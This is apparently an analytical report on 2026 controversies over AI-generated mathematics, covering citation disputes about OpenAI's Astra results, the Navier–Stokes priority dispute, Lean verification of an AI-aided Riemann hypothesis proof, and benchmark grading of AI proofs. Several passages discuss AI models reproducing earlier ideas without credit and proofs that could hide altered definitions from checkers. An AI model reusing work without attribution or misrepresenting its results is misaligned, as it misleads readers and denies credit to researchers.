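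Miller's account is milder in places than the version in the press. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's proof "hinges on" an argument from the 2016 paper and quoted Miller as saying that the company was acting "in a deliberate way." In his note, Miller wrote that he was "deeply impressed" by the result and compared the case to an academic announcing a stunning theorem while plagiarizing "less-critical details." He stopped reading on the second page and did not look for further examples, though he considered it reasonable to expect the same problem elsewhere in the document.

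It is also unclear whether the citation was missing. Miller wrote that OpenAI had not cited the paper. *ThanksNOTgiving*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, is scathing about OpenAI but says that the company's paper cites it once, for a preliminary step. The two accounts may both be right, because Miller was commenting on the companion document, not the main paper, and OpenAI said in August that it would update the paper. If the blog is right about the main paper, the remaining complaint is that OpenAI credited Cohn and Miller for something minor and not for the idea Miller cares about.

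### The non-sofic group and its sources

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if shufflings of a finite set can imitate every finite piece of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. The question of whether all groups are sofic goes back to Mikhail Gromov in 1999 and Benjamin Weiss shortly afterwards. An account from the Rényi Institute (2026), the Budapest research institute where Gábor Kun works, describes how Astra's proof combines earlier theorems with a new step:

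1. Suppose that a certain group is sofic, and draw the shufflings that imitate it as networks of points and links.
2. Kun proved in 2016 that if the group has a kind of rigidity called property (T), each network breaks up, after negligible changes, into expanders. An expander is a network so well connected that one cannot split off a large part by cutting only a few links.
3. Kun and Andreas Thom proved in 2019 what happens when the imitation uses just one expander. Any second group whose operations commute with those of the first must then closely resemble finite groups.
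4. Kun's theorem supplies many expanders, whereas the Kun–Thom theorem needs a single one. Astra found a way to match the separate expanders and extract one that works.
5. Astra chose the second group to be a copy of Thompson's group V, which does not resemble finite groups in the required way. This is a contradiction, so the original group cannot be sofic.

The proof clearly owes a great deal to Kun and Thom. To identify what was new in it, the Cambridge group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio constructed a different non-sofic group from the same central criterion in *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026). He concluded that the criterion itself was the main novelty. Experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved it, he wrote, but might not have thought to state it. There are countless ways to strengthen the earlier theorem, many of them false or useless, and an AI model can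 run long enough to try them. Thom was more generous and called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary."

OpenAI credited the sources in its paper. The Rényi Institute, which had an interest in defending its own researcher, wrote on August 4 that the manuscript "explicitly identifies" the two theorems as the principal inputs to this part of the proof. The companion document also names Kun and Thom. The article's statement that both results use recent ideas "without properly citing them" is therefore misleading about the non-sofic group, where the problem was mostly in the announcement.

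### The claim of no progress and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI originally wrote in the announcement that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade." For the non-sofic group, this was at best badly misleading. Kun's theorem was ten years old, and the Kun–Thom theorem only seven. Thom and Vadim Alekseev had developed the same ideas further in a paper that appeared on August 7, after circulating among colleagues for about a month. Most readers would have taken OpenAI's sentence to mean that the subject had stalled, when in fact Astra's proof depended on its recent progress. Someone could still defend the sentence on the grounds that no one had yet found a non-sofic group.

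OpenAI removed the claim on August 3, according to a footnote by Fournier-Facio. That was two days after the announcement and a few days before Scientific American's article. The new text says that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a long-standing open problem. flyingpenguin complained that OpenAI kept the original date on the page and added no note about the change.

OpenAI's paper contained the correct information, but the company's publicity contradicted it. This is the clearest breach of professional norms in the episode. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, it comes close to language that detracts from the work of others, and under the European code, it comes close to misrepresenting achievements. It fits the federal definition poorly, because that definition covers inventing or distorting research and taking other people's ideas.

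An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians." It planned to make small updates to the paper that week, "consistent with standard academic practice." The reply did not address Miller's allegation of plagiarism or explain the origin of the claim about a decade without progress. Taking responsibility for correctness is a smaller commitment than it sounds, because Lean had already checked the arguments and the experts were complaining about credit.

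The company had a point about updates, however. Fournier-Facio posted the first version of his note on the evening of August 1, and it also lacked some citations. Two colleagues, Goulnara Arzhantseva and Marcin Kotowski, told him what was missing, and he added it. Others corrected a mathematical typo and simplified the end of his proof. He called such help an essential part of doing mathematics, possible only if the author "is named and lists an email address." He pointedly invited readers to compare OpenAI's paper on this point.

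Miller found no contact address, tried other ways of reaching the people involved, and had received no response as of August 16. Human mathematicians are expected to answer when someone writes to them about a missing citation, even though they are not expected to get every citation right in a first draft. OpenAI's statement that it was meeting the same standards is hardest to accept on this point.

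### How strong the case for misconduct is

To get from these events to the signatories' accusation, one needs four claims:

- OpenAI used other mathematicians' ideas without credit.
- This amounted to plagiarism.
- The company acted knowingly or recklessly.
- The same is true of AI companies in general.

**Missing credit** is the best supported of the four, though only in part. OpenAI credited Kun and Thom in the paper but slighted them in the announcement, and it probably gave Cohn and Miller too little credit for the Mellin transform. The main objection is that these are gaps in an otherwise substantial effort to give credit, since the companion document alone has a bibliography of 90 items. Two complaints about ten results also do not establish a systematic pattern. But most of the other eight may not have had a reader as motivated as Miller, so the lack of complaints about them is weak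 evidence that their citations are good.

The problem of uncredited work had come up earlier, after OpenAI announced in May that it had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician named Wood said that the literature contained "very similar ideas" that the proof did not credit. Wood added that it would be "professional malpractice" for a human who knew of those results to leave them out. That charge depends on knowing of the results, and it is unclear how to apply this condition to a language model.

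Plagiarism requires taking an idea from a source. Miller believed that OpenAI had surely trained its models on the 2016 paper, and asked what else could explain the similarity. Independent rediscovery is one possible explanation. The Mellin transform is a standard tool for problems about scale, and a capable mathematician working on these functions might well try it without having read Cohn and Miller. According to the companion document, Astra turned to the transform after other methods had failed. But a second AI model wrote that account afterwards, from Astra's reasoning and the finished papers, so it is limited evidence of where the idea came from.

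Outsiders have no good way to settle this. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argued that it is very hard to tell whether a model has reasoned its way to a result or repeated someone's work without attribution, because the training data and the record of the interaction "remain opaque." OpenAI could help by releasing Astra's full reasoning and saying whether the 2016 paper was in the training data. Even that might not settle the question, because a model can learn an idea in training and later reproduce it with no trace of the source.

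Thom has raised the more troubling possibility that his private ChatGPT sessions contributed to the training data behind the non-sofic proof. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that he says OpenAI gave him a misleading answer, and that the company had not publicly addressed his posts. If he were right, OpenAI might have benefited from unpublished ideas that no literature search could find. So far this is a suspicion, and the published papers of 2016 and 2019 are enough to explain the resemblance to his work. When a similar question came up over Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck emphatically denied it had happened (Scientific American, 2026).

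In practice, mathematicians care less about where an idea came from than about whether the authors looked for earlier work and cited it. People prepared OpenAI's manuscripts, and a short search would have led them to Cohn and Miller's paper. If they missed it, they fell short of the mathematical society's guidelines, whether or not Astra had copied anything. Under the European code, the lapse could count as inaccurate citation. Calling it plagiarism is much harder to justify without knowing that someone at OpenAI took the idea from its source.

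The case is weakest on whether OpenAI acted knowingly or recklessly, partly because of what Miller himself wrote. He considered two explanations: that OpenAI had been careless about citations, or that it was "not capable of finding" the right ones because a language model digests the literature so thoroughly. He preferred to believe the second. Inability is close to honest error, and even carelessness is not recklessness under the federal definition unless the person knew of the risk. What he wrote is also hard to reconcile with his remark to Scientific American that the company was acting deliberately.

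A better argument for recklessness starts from Wood's comments in May. By August, OpenAI had public notice that its models could reproduce known ideas without crediting them. It still published ten more results, gave readers no address for corrections and claimed that nobody had made progress for a decade. The federal test, however, requires indifference to the risk. The citations to Kun and Thom suggest that at least some of the staff took the risk seriously, and the quick removal of the false claim is also evidence against indifference. A record of the literature searches that OpenAI's staff made before publication would settle the matter, but the company has not released one. There is no federal proceeding, but in one, refusing to hand over research records that one claims to have would itself be evidence of misconduct.

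It is also unclear who would be accused. Under Part 93, an investigation that recommends a finding of misconduct must identify the individuals responsible. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) noted that the technical paper on the unit-distance problem listed only "OpenAI" as its author. Bubeck had objected to singling out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof, because he regarded the result as an achievement of the whole company. Most publishers do not accept an AI tool as an author, since it cannot take responsibility for a paper. A corporate byline avoids that problem but gives readers no particular person to hold responsible for a missing citation. Fournier-Facio blamed the publicity department rather than the mathematicians, but outsiders cannot check whether he is right.

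On this evidence, a panel applying the federal test seems unlikely to find misconduct. A panel of mathematicians applying their own society's guidelines would probably criticize OpenAI for the false claim about progress, the treatment of the 2016 paper and the failure to answer Miller. Those faults are real, but much more ordinary than the letter's wording suggests.

**AI companies in general.** The Scientific American article covers only OpenAI's ten results, but other developers publish mathematics too. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (September 8, 2026), Anthropic employees described asking Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved statement about prime numbers. Claude did not prove it but improved a related bound. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said this showed that AI could do "interesting mathematical research" and not just solve problems people give it. Google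 DeepMind has also used its models to find new results.

None of this shows how well Anthropic or Google credits earlier work, and their absence from the article does not clear them. To accuse either company fairly, a critic would need to identify an earlier paper, an idea from it and a result that used the idea without credit, as Miller tried to do for OpenAI. The critic would then have to ask whether the authors could easily have found the paper, what they knew when they published, and what they did once someone told them.

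To support a charge of misconduct against AI companies in general, the signatories needed at least one documented case from a company other than OpenAI, and they gave none. They could reply that the companies train similar models on similar literature and have the same commercial reasons to exaggerate. Chu's point about language models losing track of their sources also applies to Claude and Gemini as much as to ChatGPT. These similarities are a good reason to expect citation problems at every company and to check for them. But misconduct depends on what particular people did and knew, and two companies with similar models can handle a missing citation very differently.

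## Priority, scooping and the Navier–Stokes dispute

The signatories of the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* also complained that AI companies scoop other mathematicians "at the last mile," when a proof is nearly finished. A company could cite every source correctly and still do this, so the complaint is separate from the one about missing citations in August. Arguments about it tend to mix up four things that can happen when two groups reach similar results:

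- In independent discovery, neither group uses anything it learned from the other.
- In scooping, one group knows that another is close to a result and publishes it first. It may know nothing about the other group's method.
- In plagiarism, one group takes the other's ideas, published or not, without giving credit.
- In the use of unpublished work, one group draws on drafts or conversations that the other never agreed to share for that purpose. Naming the source afterwards does not put this right.

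A single act can be scooping, plagiarism and use of unpublished work at once, as when a mathematician overhears a rival's method, races to finish the proof and leaves the rival's name out of the paper. Close timing can also be innocent. On the night of September 7, 2026, two unconnected teams released work on whether the Euler equations of fluid flow can break down, and Tao (2026) attributed the timing to "sheer coincidence."

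### Whether mathematicians have to hold back

The codes that mathematicians usually cite do not seem to forbid scooping. US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and a mathematician can give all the credit that the American Mathematical Society asks for and still publish first. The signatories appealed to a custom much looser than a ban, writing only that mathematicians "take care" not to scoop one another.

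The custom matters most to people early in their careers. A PhD student may spend years on one problem, and somebody else's paper can take away most of the thesis's value. Chu's August essay describes a colleague who writes up a younger researcher's strategy first, which would do this kind of harm. When two groups find they have the same result, they often agree to post their papers on the same day or merge them.

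The custom is weaker for famous problems. Nobody can reserve a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has publicly offered a $1 million prize. If everyone else had to stop working on a problem once one group reported progress, a group that was stuck could hold up a whole field.

Nobody seems to have measured how often mathematicians keep to the custom, and the best-known cases are the ones that went wrong. In 1948 Atle Selberg found a formula that brought an elementary proof of the prime number theorem within reach. Paul Erdős heard about it and supplied a further step, and Selberg then completed the proof. Both knew exactly what each had contributed, but they disagreed about who was entitled to finish the proof and whether to publish together, and they wrote separate papers.

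A company has less reason to comply than a mathematician does. Mathematicians who scoop their colleagues may later have trouble getting a job or a recommendation, and OpenAI needs neither. But in August OpenAI said that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and it can't easily claim that while exempting itself from this one.

There is also a case for holding companies to a stricter standard. Overtaking someone used to take months of work, which protected unfinished projects even from inconsiderate rivals. A company can now put thousands of AI agents on a problem over a weekend. After OpenAI did so in September, Tao wrote that "even the rumor of someone working on a massive problem" can set off such an effort, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas. Tao (2026) had also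 warned on September 3 that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to a moving fluid. They account for pressure, viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and any external forces. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The Euler equations are a simpler version without viscosity.

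The problem is whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always keep moving smoothly. If not, the speed at some point in the fluid would grow without limit in a finite time, which is called a blowup, or singularity. Real fluids cannot do this because they consist of molecules, so a blowup would reveal a limit of the equations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* noted that it would have no immediate practical consequences.

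The Clay Institute's official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, a fluid can blow up, and the proof may use a smooth outside force. If the force didn't have to be smooth, the proof would be trivial, because an infinitely strong push would produce an infinite speed. Scientific American described forcing as an "often-ignored" part of the problem.

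Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had taken the forced route for several years. Their method builds a flow in layers:

1. Start with a smooth flow and add a small ripple that varies over much shorter distances.
2. Choose the ripple so that the existing flow amplifies it enormously just before the intended moment of blowup.
3. Use the outside force to absorb whatever error remains in the equations.
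4. Treat the result as the new starting flow and repeat with a finer ripple.

After infinitely many layers, the flow blows up. But the small forces from all the layers also add up, and their sum may not be smooth. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but with a rough force. According to Quanta Magazine, two AI-assisted teams appear to have overcome this obstacle in the summer of 2026. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

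### What OpenAI's agents proved

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI's September 8 announcement, reports that the company's researchers heard rumors on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had been training a new internal model since August 28 and set it to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems. For Navier–Stokes, they gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others.

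The researchers also gave the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

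On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved statements C and D. In the solution, a fluid at rest begins to spin under a smooth force. The vortex spirals inward and stretches, becoming ever thinner and faster, although its total energy stays finite. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms in the equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. Another OpenAI model translated the proof into Lean in another 17 hours. According to Live Science, OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

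### Buckmaster's account

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on the same family of problems for about a year. Buckmaster described this as a private collaboration that involved neither employer. They started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method and used several companies' models, including Claude and Codex. On August 15 they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by August 22 they had checked it in Lean. In a statement quoted by Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read." The pair planned to spend some weeks rewriting it.

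By Buckmaster's account, Alpöge then heard that someone had passed news of their progress to OpenAI. On September 3 Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician there that the pair had results and would post them shortly. The mathematician replied the same day, offered computing power and asked for details so that they could avoid competing. Buckmaster suggested talking the following week.

On September 6, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, joined two calls, and Buckmaster learned that an OpenAI model had proved a blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force. Buckmaster recalled two proposals. In one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found the proof. Live Science reported that both proposals required removing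 Alpöge as an author, but Buckmaster mentioned that condition only for the second.

He turned both down. According to Buckmaster, when he said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" The pair posted three papers just before midnight on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologized for the state of the Euler paper, calling it "AI slop." Before OpenAI announced anything, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that extending the pair's work to Navier–Stokes looked "very feasible" in the near future.

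Buckmaster was suspicious for two reasons. Hardly anyone he knew of was working with smooth forces, so he was alarmed to hear that OpenAI had used one. The pair had also put all their drafts into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but he said he got no answer about training.

At first Buckmaster wrote that he was not accusing anyone. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助* that he later thought the method and the timing strongly suggested that OpenAI had used the pair's data, though he still said there was no evidence that it had.

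### OpenAI's replies

Bubeck responded in posts on X on September 8. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* presented his response alongside Buckmaster's account. Bubeck said he had approached the pair believing that they, too, had solved Navier–Stokes. In his first message to Alpöge, he offered the pair all the academic credit. When he learned that they had solved only the Euler problem, he discussed making Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof. He acknowledged saying that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, but said he was referring to OpenAI's paper and had never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work.

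The two men therefore agree that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off the Navier–Stokes paper. OpenAI understandably did not want a rival's employee as an author of its result. But the offer to Buckmaster was strange by academic standards, since he had neither found nor seen the proof. Bubeck apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words", and said that he had retracted it during the call. He denied making a threat.

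OpenAI's announcement supports Buckmaster on one smaller point. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model needed "very little human input," which Buckmaster said turned out to be untrue. The announcement describes people choosing the easier problems, moving agents between tasks and circulating their best ideas. Bubeck could reply that these people were managing the work, not doing the mathematics. He said nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

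OpenAI's position on user data changed within about a day. On September 8, the company wrote that its researchers and agents had not seen any of the pair's work before its release. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had improved its models. On the evening of September 9, OpenAI told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, even through training. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quoted both statements.

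The later statement is stronger but narrower. It covers two months, including the August breakthrough, so if it is true, the finished Euler proof did not reach the model through Buckmaster's prompts. But the pair had worked together for most of a year, and the statement leaves out Buckmaster's earlier prompts and all of Alpöge's. The two statements are compatible, but it is unclear what the company had checked between them.

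### The November proof

On November 20, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Buckmaster and Alpöge had gone on to prove a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI and a proof in Lean. They and Matei Coiculescu had also written a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force. Tao thought the Navier–Stokes paper still needed work before it was a professionally written proof.

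For Navier–Stokes, they took a different route from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers. They used a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Because a force of zero is perfectly smooth, a blowup without a force also settles the version that allows one. Credit for announcing each of the main results first is now divided fairly evenly:

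| Blowup result | First to announce it | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | September 7 |
| Euler, no force | OpenAI | September 8 |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth force | OpenAI | September 8 |
| Navier–Stokes, no force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | November 20 |

### Which of the four it was

The dispute does not appear in the letter, but journalists soon covered the two together, especially after OpenAI left the Mathathon. The dispute is also the clearest case for testing the signatories' complaint about the last mile.

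Even OpenAI's own account is consistent with **scooping**. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, confirmed that OpenAI tried the problem because of rumors that Anthropic's models had solved one. By September 6, Bubeck knew that the pair had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force, and he thought of lending them OpenAI's model so that they could go on to solve Navier–Stokes themselves. OpenAI published on September 8. The pair's proof in November is further evidence that they were close, though they may have had better AI models by then.

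OpenAI has a partial defense. It offered a joint release, roughly as mathematicians do when they find they have the same result, and it recognized the pair's priority on the Euler problem with a force. But it made the offer only after it had finished, when the pair had to either accept OpenAI's timetable or rush out papers they were ashamed of. By waiting a few weeks, OpenAI would have lost little except a headline and perhaps the lead over Anthropic.

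Bubeck also believed he was dealing with a competitor. He said the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, and that Alpöge's posts had made the project look partly like Anthropic's. If so, this was closer to a race between two companies than to a company overtaking two academics, and the custom applies much less strongly. Anthropic's records of which models the pair used, and on what terms, would help to settle this. The pair had also used AI to finish what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Martínez-Zoroa said that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves" but that he was happy for Buckmaster. Few people would call that scooping, because the pair built on published papers and credited their predecessors generously.

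OpenAI claims **independent discovery** of the mathematics, and it may be right, even though its decision to try the problem was not independent. Its Euler proof is good evidence, because it covers the case without a force, which the pair had not solved at the time. The Navier–Stokes proof is more ambiguous. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that its method was similar to the pair's, while OpenAI wrote that the proofs "differ significantly." Similarity would not prove much, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the basic method, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and statements C and D themselves allow a smooth force.

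The dates of OpenAI's prompts would be more informative. If some agents were working on C and D from the first day, Buckmaster's inference from the word "forced" is much weaker. If OpenAI turned to forcing only after someone had told it about the pair's method, the company used unpublished work, regardless of what its model had trained on. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. Publishing them with their dates, along with the team's messages from September 1 to 5, would let others judge.

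Of the charges made on the pair's behalf, plagiarism has the least support. Buckmaster did not make it in his first statement, and a critic would need to find an idea in OpenAI's proof that was in the pair's drafts but not in earlier papers. Specialists can check for one because both sides have released their proofs. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a better case that they were denied credit, because OpenAI's announcement named neither of them. Whether that omission is more than a publicity failure depends on how the proof itself cites them.

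Buckmaster suspects the **use of unpublished work**, which outsiders cannot currently test. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at Buckmaster and Alpöge's prompts and that the agents had no live web access. That would rule out someone looking up the drafts during the project, but not earlier training on them. TNW listed the facts that would settle the question: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from those plans, and what the agents' logs contain. Buckmaster and Alpöge can say which products and plans they used, but OpenAI has the logs.

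## AI-generated proofs and the unpaid work of checking them

In September, Buckmaster apologized for posting "AI slop." He was embarrassed by the writing; he and Alpöge had already checked the proof in Lean. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* uses a similar term, "slop mathematics," without defining it. Its complaints suggest that the term means AI-generated mathematics that people produce in haste and leave for others to check. Because the term describes how people made and released the work, even a true theorem can be slop, but an AI-generated proof isn't slop if its authors have understood and rewritten it.

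### Four faults and what a formal proof removes

A hasty AI-generated paper can have at least four faults:

- The proof is false, because some step does not follow.
- The proof is correct, but nobody can follow it, sometimes not even the person who prompted the model.
- The paper repeats or uses earlier work without credit.
- The result is true and new, but of no interest to other mathematicians.

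A paper can have several of these at once, and each makes a different kind of work for its readers.

| Fault | What a formal proof does | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| False proof | Removes the fault, if the formal statement matches the claim | Reading the statement and its definitions |
| Proof nobody can follow | Nothing, and the code is usually longer than the paper | Finding the main ideas and rewriting the argument |
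| Missing credit | Nothing | Searching the literature |
| No interest | Nothing | Judging what the result is good for |

Credit has to be checked separately from correctness. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature. Those solutions were correct, so Lean would have accepted formal versions of them. A mathematician called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation," a phrase that resurfaced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

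Judging whether a result is interesting is even harder to automate. The research organization Epoch AI maintains a benchmark of unsolved problems sorted by importance. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), it sorted them using mathematicians' opinions, mainly those of its editorial board.

### The check on the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of formal checking so far came in November 2026, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The hypothesis implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code on November 20.

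Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions that people should answer before they believe an AI-written Lean proof. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) described how Lean users answered them for Alpöge's code:

1. **Is the statement right?** The code proves the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts in Lean and number theory had already reviewed many times.
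2. **Does the code compile?** A full check needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported success, and the raw proof files they exported were identical.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Someone could hide a changed definition or an extra axiom among millions of lines. Lean users therefore wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
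4. **Is the checker itself sound?** Lean's kernel has had at least one serious bug, which its developers fixed within four hours of its discovery. Several independently written checkers examined the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes. One took 27 minutes and another just over three.

Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quoted a November 21 statement in which the two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof. The proof is now far less likely to contain a false step than an ordinary refereed paper. The statement covered the classical hypothesis, but not the generalization that Alpöge included in the same code.

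The proof still has the second fault in an extreme form. Alpöge and Claude's prose version runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to 科学网's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), and they withheld it because of its length and published a four-page note instead. Reading the prose version at 40 pages a day would take 17 years. Tao warned that mathematicians would take a long time to digest the proof. The Fields medalist James Maynard was inclined to believe it, but he also thought its ideas would take time to understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved, because its prize rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

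### First Proof's third batch

First Proof, a nonprofit foundation run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems and has experts grade the answers. Its third batch, in October 2026, is the best available evidence on the first three faults, because the reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The foundation also chose the problems in advance, so no company could publish only its successes.

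Mathematicians submitted problems that they had already solved but not published, each with a proof of at most 12 pages. The foundation chose ten. A model could not have found these proofs in its training data or online. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems:

- GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model, used directly
- Siege, built by Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5
- ProofCouncil, built by an academic team on several companies' models, including GPT-6 Astra
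- MerLean, built by another team on two OpenAI models
- Humanize, built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run

All but the first are harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, divide a problem into steps and check the work. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty expert reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9 to grade the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. A wrong answer scored worse than no answer, so submitting a doubtful proof could lower a system's score.

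First Proof (2026) announced on October 14 that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra seven, each two more than in the previous batch. Each problem was solved by at least one system, but every answer from Humanize contained major errors.

The other scores were much weaker. The reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. First Proof called the exposition "generally weak," and a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition. The best system made few mathematical errors but still left much work for a careful editor.

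GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 to produce, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. Thirty experts spent two days grading at most 50 solutions, which is 60 days of expert time, not counting any work outside the meeting. An ordinary referee might need less time, since several reviewers may have read each solution. But these problems had short known proofs, and the reviewers could compare each answer with a human solution, which a referee cannot do for a new theorem.

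### The October 6 release

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, a much larger and less orderly test. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI warned readers that results without a formal proof might contain errors, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026).

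A sign error caused the next day's three withdrawals. According to Retraction Watch, it invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts by October 10, and describes repairs on this scale as normal for research mathematics. The 17 faulty manuscripts are just over 2% of the 722, but the true figure is probably higher, because four days was far too short for anyone to find all the errors.

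About 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other manuscripts needed checking line by line, and some depended on one another. One 62-page paper contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other unconfirmed papers from the release, so a referee would have to check all three.

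The release's best-known result is a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, which came with a Lean proof. The 199-page paper proves that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The full hypothesis says that the important zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had previously been unable to exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that for a human the result would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked," as quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

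The forum Proofs and Prompts collected other reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist in China, found almost all the major open problems in his field in the group theory section. Roman Sauer, the letter's 13th signatory, noticed that OpenAI's model had used one of his favorite techniques in two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative." His comment is strong evidence against dismissing the release as slop, since he had signed a letter against AI-generated mathematics a month earlier.

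Henry Wilton, the 15th signatory, was much more critical. At least thirteen of the problems mattered to him, and he expected that checking and digesting the proofs would take months. After a quick look, he thought the write-ups "vary wildly in quality." He also objected that OpenAI named no authors, submitted nothing to journals and had not explained how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. OpenAI had, however, said that it gave the model about 4,000 problems, which allows a rough estimate of the failure rate. But it released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

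Some of the writing was very bad. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin." Someone reading such a paper in a GitHub repository has to make sense of it or give up, whereas an editor can reject it and ask for a rewrite.

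### Who did the checking

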